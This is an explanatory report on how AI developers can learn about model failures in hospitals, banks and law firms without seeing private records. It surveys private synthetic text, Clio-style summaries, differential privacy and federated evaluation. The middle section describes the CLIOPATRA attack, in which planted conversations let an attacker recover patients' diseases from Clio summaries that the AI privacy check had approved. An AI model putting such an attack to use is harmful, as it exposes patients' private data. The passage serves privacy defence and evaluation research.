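*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. The first trains a language model on the private notes, limiting each note's influence on the training and adding random noise, and then has the model write new notes. In the second, a public model writes candidate notes, and software scores them by their similarity to the private ones, adding noise to the scores. The public model then writes variations on the highest-scoring candidates, and the process repeats.

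Both methods copy style better than content. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) created about 200,000 records about fictional creatures. They trained a generator on these records and had it write synthetic ones. Then they trained a fresh copy of the same starting model on the synthetic records and asked it questions about the creatures.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers: facts in about 200 records | Correct answers: facts in one record |
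|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Real records | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| Synthetic records without differential privacy | 92.5% | 2.1% |
| Synthetic records, epsilon 100 | 13.7% | 0.8% |
| Synthetic records, epsilon 10 | 3.9% | 0.8% |

The private synthetic records still looked much like the originals. Their similarity score fell only from 0.83 without privacy protection to 0.73 at epsilon 10. Privacy had a similar drawback for medical text. In *SynthTextEval* (2025), private synthetic clinical notes repeated fewer names and other specifics from the real notes, but were less useful for training a model to assign diagnosis codes.

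Rare failures tend to disappear from synthetic text because differential privacy is designed to hide the contribution of any one record. A hospital with 14 reversed negations has far fewer than the 200 records per fact that already proved too few. Bao and colleagues go further and deliberately keep their synthetic text away from any private text with few close neighbours, which protects unusual patients but also removes unusual failures.

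Common failures may survive better than these figures suggest. A stock phrase such as "denies chest pain" is closer to style than to an arbitrary fact like a fictional creature's weight. Liu and colleagues did not test whether synthetic text makes a model fail, but a vendor could find out by running the synthetic notes through its scribe and keeping those the scribe gets wrong. This would not reduce privacy any further, since it involves only synthetic notes. The vendor could also pool failures from many hospitals. Bao and colleagues designed a way to do this in which no single party holds everyone's text, provided the two servers involved don't share information with each other.

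Unusual records are also the hardest to protect. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, tried to work out from synthetic text which records had been used to generate it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their best attacks on unusual records scored 0.79 to 0.83 without differential privacy and 0.55 to 0.65 with it. About a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining risk. Nothing about a record predicted whether it would be in that tenth, so a vendor would have to audit each synthetic collection before releasing it.

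### Who does the work, and what it costs

The vendor is usually best placed to reduce a case because it can rerun the whole product, but its contract must allow it to use the transcript for this. A law firm that uses a research tool through a web page has to do more by hand, though a lawyer can often write a neutral question in minutes.

Short inputs need little computing. Zhou and colleagues needed about 14 calls to the model per prompt, but their prompts averaged under 20 words and they set the models to answer as consistently as possible. A full consultation would need more calls, and each call would take more computing.

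Staff time is likely to cost more than computing. If a nurse takes 20 seconds to check each draft, the 330 runs in the earlier table take nearly two hours and the 11,100 runs take about 62. The hospital can avoid most of this work by automating the check, since it already knows what to look for. A simple program can check whether "chest pain" appears without a denial, whether a bank's draft mentions a particular transfer, or whether a legal answer cites a particular overruled case.

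A single short case can also mislead the developer. *SEDCoT* warns that reducing a case too early can produce too narrow a fix, such as one that corrects "denies chest pain" but not "denies fever". Zhou and colleagues used the phrases they had isolated to generate about 1,000 new test prompts per model. A hospital could similarly send 50 invented variations and report how many failed.

### Long documents and unknown causes

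If an AI scribe fails only when it reads 50 pages of patient history, cutting pages may remove the failure because the input is shorter. The hospital can instead replace the pages one at a time with invented pages of about the same length. If the scribe still fails with 49 invented pages, the hospital needs to examine only the one real page left. But if each replacement makes the failure slightly rarer, the cause is probably spread through the record, and no small case will reproduce it.

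Synthetic text is little help with long records. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) notes that tests of private synthetic text often cut documents off at 128 or 256 tokens, roughly 100 or 200 words. Good results on such short texts are little evidence that synthetic text would work for a 50-page history.

A law firm would have similar trouble with the ferry contract. A lawyer might need days to write a new contract with the same structure for an industry in which the firm has no clients. If the model then read it correctly, the firm would still have no case to send.

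## Can developers learn from summaries and counts alone?

A deployer that can't build a test case may still describe the model's failures in general terms, or count them. Summaries and counts can show a developer that a fault is common, and sometimes which model version or kind of text it affects. They are poor at revealing rare faults, and an engineer who wants to reproduce a fault usually has to write a new test case from the description.

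### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, is the tool Anthropic uses to study conversations with Claude without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. The prompt tells Claude to leave out private details.
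2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. The software drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude looks at examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

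"Private" here covers small organisations as well as people, so a description shouldn't identify a 15-person law firm. To test the tool, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 conversations on known topics, and it put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Hospitals, banks and law firms are mostly absent from Clio's research results. The research version excludes business accounts and all API traffic. Anthropic runs another version for safety work, which covers some API traffic but excludes certain customers with zero data retention. That version has no minimum group size, and Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that a small number of authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts.

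If its contracts allow it, an application vendor could build a similar tool for its own customers' conversations and send the developer only the descriptions. Anthropic has published the method, and a small company could afford it.

### The 2026 pilot

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations. The groups were a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, none from Team, Enterprise or API customers. The researchers saw only categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

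The Stanford lab found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. METR took its sample from the weeks before and after a model release to compare the two models. A developer could compare failure rates in the same way.

Anthropic also gave the group descriptions to a security lab at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the lab did not re-identify anyone. The lab did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. The same problem could be more serious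 for a vendor, because a phrase from one bank's house template might reveal which bank had the failures.

#### Why the tool can overstate failures

If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong. Anthropic warns that the results then overstate how common and serious problems are, and advises giving Claude a "nothing notable" option. The group descriptions can exaggerate further, because the prompt that produces them slightly favours groups that clearly describe harm. A correct answer given without hedging might end up in a group labelled "overconfidence".

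Researchers have trouble catching such errors because they can't read the conversations. The three groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions for this reason. The 94% accuracy figure doesn't help either, because it measures how well the tool identifies topics, not mistakes.

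Even when an AI reviewer can answer "nothing notable", its false alarms can outnumber rare failures. Suppose an AI scribe reverses a patient's denial in one note in 10,000. The reviewer catches every reversal but also flags 1% of the good notes. In 500,000 notes, it will flag 50 real failures and about 5,000 notes with nothing wrong.

Group sizes are also a poor measure of frequency. Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups, so a group may double in size from one month to the next without any change in the model. Anthropic recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring how common something is, because software can tally the answers. The open-ended groups are more useful for finding out what each category contains.

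### Minimum group sizes and rare failures

Summary tools drop small groups of conversations because a description of only three consultations could easily identify a patient. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted unique strings, such as email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When software described each group by quoting examples, planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 groups that contained them. Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per group and removed anything that looked like an identifier. The leaks stopped, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. The removal software had patterns that matched the planted strings, so it would probably do worse on real identifiers.

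Rare failures are likely to fall in groups too small to be reported. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but possibly serious patterns. If a group must contain 50 conversations to be reported and a failure occurs once in 10,000, a developer would have to analyze about 500,000 conversations to find 50 failures on average. The chance of finding at least 50 in that sample is only about half, and raising it to 95% takes roughly 620,000 conversations.

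A hospital that produces 1,000 notes a day would need more than 16 months to reach 500,000, while a vendor with forty such hospitals would need less than two weeks. Each study in Anthropic's pilot was half that size, so it would have contained about 25 such failures.

These figures assume that all the failures end up in the same group. Suppose one note says a patient has chest pain when the patient denied it, and another makes the same mistake about fever. A tool that groups notes by topic would put the first with the heart patients and the second with the infections, and neither group's description might mention the error. The question given to the tool therefore has to be about the error itself.

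Leaving a small group out of a summary doesn't always hide it. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% showed medium frustration. Anyone can work out that the one remaining user showed high frustration.

### Can an attacker recover one person's data?

In *CLIOPATRA*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. They mixed synthetic medical conversations into a sample of WildChat. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, could add conversations to the dataset, and tried to learn the patient's disease from the published descriptions.

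On a copy of Clio running on Qwen models, the attack recovered the disease from up to 65% of the target conversations, and its answers were almost always correct. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's prompts, it recovered the disease from 17% and gave no wrong answers. A stronger version of the attack, which guessed whenever it was unsure, got 39% right, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts alone.

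The attack was much less effective in a large pool. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it recovered the disease from 26% of the targets in a pool of 1,000 conversations but 2% in a pool of 100,000. The AI privacy check approved all 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease.

Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant conversations, but that doing so is "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a large enough group and pass a human review.

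Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They think the Imperial College test didn't rule this out, and that Clio's privacy depends on how hard it is to insert many conversations, possibly millions. They cite a threat report as evidence that malicious actors already do this routinely.

Anthropic is probably right that the attack would recover little from its own very large pool. A single hospital's pool is far smaller, which would help an attacker, but outsiders can't easily add consultations to a hospital's scribe. A bank's public chatbot is more exposed, because anyone can type into it.

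### Differential privacy

Minimum group sizes and AI checks make leaks less likely, but they don't put a provable limit on what a result reveals about one person. Differential privacy does. Let D and D′ be two collections of records that are identical except that one contains an extra record, and let M be the procedure that produces the published result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E:

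Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

When epsilon (ε) is 0.1 and delta (δ) is zero, adding or removing one note changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. The result would be almost equally likely if the note had never existed. When epsilon is 5, the factor is about 148, so the protection is much weaker. Delta is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit, often about one in a million.

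The usual way to protect a count is to add *Laplace noise*, a random number that is most likely to be near zero. If each note can change the count by at most one, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 when ε is 0.1.

If a hospital counts 12 failures and adds this noise, the published figure will be off by more than 12 about 30% of the time, and below zero about 15% of the time. A developer couldn't tell from that figure whether the hospital had any failures.

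Pooling counts helps because the errors partly cancel. If 100 hospitals each have 12 failures and each adds noise that typically shifts its count by about 14.1, the total of 1,200 is typically off by about 141 (√100 × 14.1), or 12%. That is accurate enough to show a widespread fault. If the hospitals trust the vendor with their exact counts, the vendor can add noise once, to the total, which is then off by only about 14.

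The noise grows if the hospital publishes more figures about the same notes. If one note can affect ten counts, keeping the overall epsilon at 0.1 means giving each count an epsilon of 0.01, and the noise on each rises to about 141. Protecting a patient takes more noise than protecting a single note. A patient with five notes can change a count by five, so the noise has to be five times as large.

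Hospitals don't always need to add random noise to error counts, because a single exact count sent to a vendor usually identifies nobody. The risk is greater when someone publishes the count frequently. If it rises from 12 to 13 on a day when only one patient visited, anyone who knows about the visit can infer that the patient's note contained an error.

### Summaries with a privacy guarantee

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. The system groups conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to the group sizes and drops groups whose noisy sizes are too small. For a sample of conversations in each group, an AI model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and passes the most common keywords to another model, which writes the summary. That model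 never receives a conversation, so it can't repeat a patient's words.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The table shows how many of the topics in ordinary summaries also appeared in Urania's. Each epsilon is the total for all of Urania's steps.

| Total epsilon | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
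| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. AI judges still preferred Urania's summaries to the ordinary ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because Urania's were more focused. But both kinds scored below 1.4 out of 5 on average, so the preference is weak evidence that Urania's summaries are good.

Urania resisted the CLIOPATRA attack better than Clio. At an epsilon of 25, a weaker privacy guarantee than would be acceptable in most real systems, the attacker's confident answers were right between 15% and 51% of the time, depending on the model. They were always right against Clio in the same test. At an epsilon of 50, they were also always right against Urania when it ran on Qwen models.

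In *Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a short summary and five keywords for each conversation. Software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps only the common keywords. A model then proposes topics based on those keywords and assigns each conversation to one, and the process repeats within each topic.

With stricter privacy, fewer keywords remain and Calliope's topics become broader, while Urania's groups can become almost random. AI judges found it easier to match conversations to Calliope's descriptions than to Urania's, but they did about equally well with both systems at spotting a conversation from another group. Calliope costs about $175 for a large collection of short texts, compared with $40 for Urania.

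If no keywords remain, Calliope's model generates topics from general knowledge. That may be harmless in a study of what people ask chatbots, but it could give a developer looking for faults a plausible list of scribe errors that no hospital had reported. Urania's summaries can describe only faults that fit its keyword list, so a new kind of failure might not appear in them.

Both systems protect individual conversations but not a person's whole history of conversations. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out this limit in Urania, and the limit matters for patients who visit often.

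Google has shown that strong privacy is practical with enough data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. They dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations and published results for about 800 groups, with a total epsilon of at most 0.04. The noise still kept them from precisely comparing how people worded their prompts. A hospital with a few thousand notes would get much less from the same method.

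### From a summary to a test case

A summary is most useful to an engineer when text of the kind it describes is enough to trigger the fault. An engineer given the description "notes that reverse a patient's denial" can write a few hundred invented consultations and see which ones produce the error. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic found faults in the company's safety classifiers in a similar way. They had Claude rate conversations for harm and looked for groups where its ratings disagreed with the classifiers' ratings. The classifiers were wrongly flagging résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The paper illustrates the second error with an invented character, which an engineer could use as a test.

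This approach fails when the description leaves out whatever caused the fault. A summary such as "omits allergies from long records" doesn't include what was in the records. If an engineer invented fifty long records and the model handled them all correctly, the engineer still wouldn't know whether a later version had fixed the fault or the invented records lacked whatever triggered it.

Without a failing case, the developer can check a repair only by watching whether the count falls. Suppose a repair halves the failures from 50 to 25 in every 500,000 notes. Exact counts would probably show the improvement. But if each count has noise with a standard deviation of 14, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 20, so a fall of 25 could easily be chance.

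Counts are more informative when they are broken down by details such as model version, input length and the route the request took. In 2025, a bug at Anthropic sent requests to the wrong servers. Failure counts for each route might have helped its engineers find the bug without anyone sharing a prompt.

But each added detail makes the groups smaller. If a vendor divides 1,200 failures by four model versions, five input lengths and ten medical specialties, it has 200 groups with an average of six failures each. A minimum size of 50 would remove nearly all of them, and the noise would obscure the rest. The vendor would do better to choose one or two details that are likely to matter.

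The vendor could also keep a private record of which conversations belong to each group. If the developer can't reproduce a fault from its description, it could ask the vendor for an example, and the vendor could ask one of the hospitals to prepare a de-identified or invented case. The hospital would look up its own records, much as customers do when they receive a safety alert about conversations they store. The developer would see only the description until the hospital agreed to send more.

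## Can the test be run where the data is kept?

The test can often be run where the data is kept. In *federated evaluation*, several hospitals run the same test on their own records and send back only the scores. The developer learns how often its model fails on real cases without receiving the records. But the hospitals must already know the correct answers, and a score alone rarely shows why the model failed.

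Testing on real records is worth this trouble because models can do much worse on them than on exam questions. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) describes BRIDGE, a benchmark that uses text from patient records, case reports and consultations. Top models scored about 92 on medical exams but 44.8% on BRIDGE.

### How federated evaluation works

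Suppose three hospitals want to test a language model that reads clinical notes and flags patients who reacted badly to a drug.

1. **Agree on the task.** A committee decides what counts as a reaction, which patients to include and how to score the model.
2. **Package the test.** The committee writes one program that puts every hospital's notes into the same format and another that calculates the scores. It packs them into containers, which are software bundles that run the same way on different computers. The developer puts the model in a third container.
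3. **Prepare the records.** Staff at each hospital mark which patients really had a reaction.
4. **Run the test.** Each hospital downloads the containers and runs the model on its own notes.
5. **Check the result.** Someone at the hospital reads the results file and decides whether to release it.
6. **Return the scores.** The committee combines the scores and shares them with the developer.

These steps follow MedPerf, an open platform (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023, *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*). Its central server records who ran which test and the result, but holds no patient data. The test doesn't need a network connection while it runs, which makes it easier for a hospital to see what the test produced. MedPerf also offers standard terms, because hospitals that share data can otherwise spend months negotiating an agreement.

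Federated evaluation differs from *federated learning*, in which each hospital trains a copy of a model on its own records and sends the changes in the model's parameters to a central server. The server averages the changes and returns the combined model, and the process repeats. According to Karargyris and colleagues, the scores from an evaluation generally carry orders of magnitude less information than these parameter changes, so evaluation puts patients at much lower risk. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which compares platforms for federated learning, notes that MedPerf doesn't support training.

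Sending a model to hospitals creates a different risk, because someone there could copy it or try to reconstruct its training data.

### The brain tumour studies

MedPerf's main early use was the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition for software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. In 2022, the organisers tested 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents.

Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* that the models did well on average. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely its outlines overlapped with a human's. Human experts typically score about 0.83 against each other, and the best model's median was above 0.9 at most institutions. But scores dropped at several institutions, and the best model failed badly on some scans, even at hospitals that had contributed other scans to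 its training data.

Most of the work was getting the software to run, which took several weeks of emails, log files and video calls. Even then, five institutions could run only some of the models. Computing time mattered less, since one graphics card could run all 41 models on 100 patients in 86 hours.

### The radiology registry

In late 2024, the American College of Radiology (ACR) launched Assess-AI, a registry that monitors imaging AI in everyday use. It covers 12 uses, including detecting collapsed lungs and bleeding in the brain.

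Assess-AI sends text about individual patients out of the hospital, so it is not strictly federated. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain that software at each site collects the AI's result, the radiologist's report and details of the scan. The hospital removes everything that identifies the patient except the date of the scan, then sends the rest to ACR. A language model reads each report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the brain. The registry then calculates how often the imaging AI and the radiologist agreed.

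Using a language model to extract the correct answers from radiologists' reports spares hospitals from marking them by hand, but it makes the answers less reliable. ACR calls them "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist checks what the model extracted. The registry also measures only whether the AI agrees with the report, so if a radiologist sees the AI's result before writing the report and wrongly accepts it, the registry counts the error as a success.

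A hospital can compare its results with those of similar hospitals, or break them down by scanner and software version. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) gives the example of a scanner upgrade that lowers one product's agreement rate. To find out why, a reviewer can open the original scan, the report and the AI's result in an application that runs at the hospital, then send feedback to the registry. Only the hospital can link the de-identified case back to the patient.

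ACR says the registry can also help developers work with customers to improve their models. However, the national dashboard described in ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide* pools data from all participating facilities, so the average could hide a weakness in one company's product. The 12 uses also concern imaging, so the registry wouldn't detect an AI scribe that records a patient's "no" as a "yes".

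Participation started slowly. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully connected at an early stage and dozens more were preparing to join. The listed fees range from $1,500 to $12,500 depending on the organisation's size, plus $500 to register. More hospitals may soon monitor their AI, because an accreditation programme that ACR announced in December 2026 will assess continuous performance monitoring, among other things. It will start with 10 pilot sites in early 2027 and cover some AI that the FDA doesn't regulate, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The non-profit ECRI is also recruiting hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices after deployment, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with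 the FDA* (2026).

### Testing a model that stays on the developer's servers

Developers of the most capable language models generally don't let customers download them. A hospital can still run the test by sending its notes to the model through the service it has already approved for patient data. It then scores the model's answers itself and reports only the scores.

Hospitals already process real records this way. *RESCUE* describes a system at Boston Children's Hospital that searches records for patients who may have a rare disease. It sends every request to an OpenAI model through a HIPAA-compliant Microsoft Azure service. The team turned off tracing, which records the steps the system takes, and web browsing, which could have sent patient data elsewhere. In *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication*, the researchers used a similar arrangement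 for GPT-4 and ran an open model on a rented Amazon machine.

Both papers treat these services as inside the hospital's firewall, but a cloud company's computers still process the records, so the hospital depends on its contract and the service's settings as well as its own security. A hospital with zero data retention should also check that the test doesn't use a feature that stores data.

MedPerf's designers planned for hosted models by replacing the model container with a small program that calls the developer's service. The hospital then has to stay connected during the test. All the hospitals should use the same model version, instructions and settings, since their scores would be hard to compare if the model changed partway through.

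Alternatively, a hospital can score the answers a product has already given in normal use, much as Assess-AI does. This requires no further processing by the developer, and it tests the whole product, including the vendor's instructions. But the hospital can't use old answers to find out whether a newer model would do better on the same patients.

Some benchmarks keep the correct answers secret from the people whose model is being tested. *MedBench v4* (2025), a Chinese medical benchmark, can send questions to a hosted model, or let users download the questions, run the model locally and upload its answers. In both cases, the benchmark's server keeps the correct answers and does the scoring. This prevents cheating, but it wouldn't suit a test on a hospital's own notes, because the answers sent to the server could contain patient details.

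Published tests of language models on private records at several hospitals are still rare, and banks appear to have published none. One close example, *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, tested at two American academic medical centres how well a language model could predict which emergency patients would return and be admitted. At Weill Cornell Medicine, the language model beat the best traditional method. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a simple statistical model that used only structured data, such as coded fields, matched the language model at much lower cost.

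The researchers attribute the difference to Vanderbilt's structured data, which was already more informative and left less for the language model to add. A traditional model using only structured data scored 0.723 at Weill Cornell and 0.799 at Vanderbilt, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer that saw results from only one centre could have badly misjudged how useful its model would be at the other.

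### What an average hides

Suppose the three hospitals testing for drug reactions get these results:

| Hospital | Reactions the model found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| B | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| C | 30 of 60 | 50% |

The pooled rate is 280 of 360, or 78%. It gives every patient equal weight, so Hospital B counts most. The plain average of the three hospitals' rates, which gives each hospital equal weight, is 73%. Neither figure shows that the model misses half the reactions at Hospital C.

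Chance is a poor explanation for that result. If the model found 78% of reactions everywhere, the probability of it finding 30 or fewer out of 60 would be less than one in 10,000. If it had found 3 of 6 at Hospital C, the rate would still be 50%, but chance would produce a rate that low or lower about one time in eight. The developer therefore needs each hospital's counts as well as its percentage.

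It also needs the number of false alarms. A model that flagged every patient would find all 360 reactions and be useless.

### Hiding each hospital's score

Hospital C may not want the developer or the other hospitals to know its score. *Secure aggregation* lets the three hospitals reveal their total without revealing their separate counts. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its count and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B choose 500, A and C choose 200, and B and C choose 700:

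- Hospital A sends 90 + 500 + 200 = 790.
- Hospital B sends 160 − 500 + 700 = 360.
- Hospital C sends 30 − 200 − 700 = −870.

The random numbers cancel, so the three figures add up to 280. Real systems use much larger random numbers and a form of arithmetic in which each masked figure reveals nothing about the count behind it. But if A and B share their counts with each other, they can subtract them from 280 and learn that C found 30, so secure aggregation protects a hospital better when many take part.

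It also hides the most important finding here, because the developer learns only the pooled 78%. *Multi-party computation* can compute other results without revealing the separate counts, such as how many hospitals scored below 60%. The developer would then learn that one hospital has a serious problem, but not which one.

*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for checking whether hiring software discriminates. It splits a private value x into two shares, x + r and x − r, where r is a random secret number. If x is 30 and r is 400, the shares are 430 and −370. Their average is 30, but neither share reveals it alone. Two organisations each hold one share and calculate the result together without reassembling anyone's private value.

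In this version, a trusted third party creates the shares, so it has to handle the private values first. A hospital could avoid that by splitting its own count into shares. The Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses multi-party computation to measure pay gaps without requiring participants to reveal private information.

*Confidential computing* protects the records and the model while the test runs. Special hardware isolates part of a computer and encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The hardware can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of which code it is running. In principle, a developer could send a private model to such a machine without letting the hospital copy it, and the hospital could supply records without letting the developer read them. Karargyris and colleagues mention that hospitals and developers can add this hardware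 to a test themselves. Running a very large model this way could require many expensive machines.

| Method | What it hides | What the parties still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Federated evaluation alone | The records | The test software, which could put patient details in the results file if nobody checks it |
| Secure aggregation | Each hospital's score | That the other hospitals won't combine what they know |
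| Multi-party computation | The figures behind a calculation | That the organisations holding the shares won't combine them |
| Confidential computing | The records and the model during the test | The hardware's maker and the code it runs |

None of these methods can show whether Hospital C marked the right patients as having reactions. They also make mistakes harder to find, because nobody outside the hospital can inspect the figures.

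### Correct answers and comparable cases

Someone has to find the 60 reactions at Hospital C before anyone can calculate that the model missed half of them. If staff check only the patients the model flagged, they will not find the reactions it missed. If 2% of patients have a reaction, finding 60 means reading about 3,000 patients' notes. At five minutes per patient, that takes 250 hours.

Even careful reviewers make mistakes. After the FeTS challenge, one of the organisers inspected the human outlines for 1,201 patients and found major errors in 125 (10.4%). Some outlines were empty, and others included blood mistaken for tumour. Removing these cases did not significantly change the results. A similar error rate wouldn't explain Hospital C's low score either. If 6 of its 60 reactions were mistakes and the model had correctly ignored all 6, its detection rate would still be only 30 of 54,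 or 56%.

Hospitals can find many of these errors by checking where the model and the reviewers disagree. Zenk and colleagues found that the 20% of scans where a leading model and the human outlines agreed least contained 54.4% of the major errors. But a hospital that corrects only those cases will make the model look better than it is, because mistakes the model and the reviewers share will remain.

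The hospitals may also be measuring different things. One might count only reactions that a doctor confirmed, while another counts every patient who reported feeling sick after taking a tablet. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) also finds differences between collections of clinical notes. One collection has much longer notes than the others, and nearly twice as many mentions of drugs as another because its patients were different. Models trained at one hospital also often perform worse at another, according to *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026). A low score can therefore reflect the hospital's definitions, its patients or a real weakness in the model.

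Breaking the scores down helps separate these explanations, but small groups can expose patients here too. If the model missed "1 of 1" reactions among teenagers, Hospital C should withhold that figure. Adding noise for differential privacy is poorly suited to a set of only 60 cases. He and colleagues cite a study of fairness measures in which noisy results were reliable with 1,000 records at an epsilon of about 0.5, but needed more than 5,000 at 0.05.

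A fixed test also finds only the failures its designers thought to look for. The test for drug reactions won't reveal that the model blames the wrong drug unless the committee decided to score that too. Doctors who use the model every day may notice such an error long before anyone adds it to the test.

### What a developer can do with a low score

The developer can ask Hospital C to sort its results by the kind of case. Suppose all three hospitals separate reactions that the notes state outright ("penicillin caused a rash") from those they only imply ("rash after starting penicillin, switched to another antibiotic"):

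| Hospital | Stated outright | Only implied |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | None |
| B | 144 of 160 | 16 of 40 |
| C | 11 of 12 | 19 of 48 |
| Total | 245 of 272 (90%) | 35 of 88 (40%) |

The model does about equally well at every hospital on the same kind of case. Hospital C scores lower because its doctors rarely state a reaction outright. The developer now knows that its model has trouble with implied reactions, and can invent notes that reproduce the problem without seeing Hospital C's patient records.

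Sorting the errors by type can help in the same way. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* compared language models on 54 clinical cases and found that models with equivalent overall accuracy made different types of errors. The study is small and comes from one centre, but it suggests that a developer should ask for counts of each error type as well as a total.

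This approach depends on choosing the right categories. If nobody suspects that the wording matters, someone at Hospital C has to read the missed cases and look for a pattern. The FeTS organisers described several common faults this way, such as software that mistook signs of another disease for swelling around a tumour. They could do this because they had some of the scans in one place. For scans that stayed at the hospitals, they concluded that finding the cause requires more information about each case, which is often unavailable for privacy reasons.

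The developer can also send new versions of the test. If Hospital C shortens the notes and the score rises, length is probably part of the problem. If different instructions help, the vendor may be able to fix the product without changing the model. Each version takes up hospital staff time, and a developer that keeps adjusting its model to the same 60 cases may end up with a model that does well only on those cases. The hospital should set some cases aside for a final check.

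After a repair, Hospital C can run the new model on the same patients and report how many results changed in each direction. Suppose the new model finds 18 reactions that the old one missed, but misses 3 that the old one found. The score rises from 30 to 45 out of 60. The developer learns that the repair mostly worked, and that there are 3 new failures to ask the hospital about.

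## What do incident databases collect, and who sees it?

Most public databases of AI incidents collect failures that have already reached the news or a courtroom, so they miss most of the errors that hospitals, banks and law firms keep confidential. Some health care organisations accept confidential reports and usually pass their findings to the company that sells the product, often an application vendor. None of the systems below has a routine step for telling the developer of the model inside the product.

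| Database or body | Who reports | What it records | Who checks it | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, mostly from news coverage | A public event and the companies allegedly involved | Editors | Anyone who reads the site |
| OECD monitor | Nobody; software collects news stories | News events involving AI | Mostly software | Anyone who reads the site |
| Lists of invented citations | Researchers, from court records | The case, the false citation, the court's response | The court | Anyone who reads the list |
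| FDA device reports | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals; others if they wish | Deaths, injuries and malfunctions | The manufacturer, then the FDA | The FDA, the manufacturer and the public |
| ECRI's network | Clinicians and health care organisations | Device and AI problems, including near misses | ECRI's experts | The reporter, and the manufacturer if ECRI finds a hazard |
| Patient safety organisations | Health care providers | Safety events | The organisation's analysts | Providers; outsiders usually get only non-identifying findings |

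### News stories and court records

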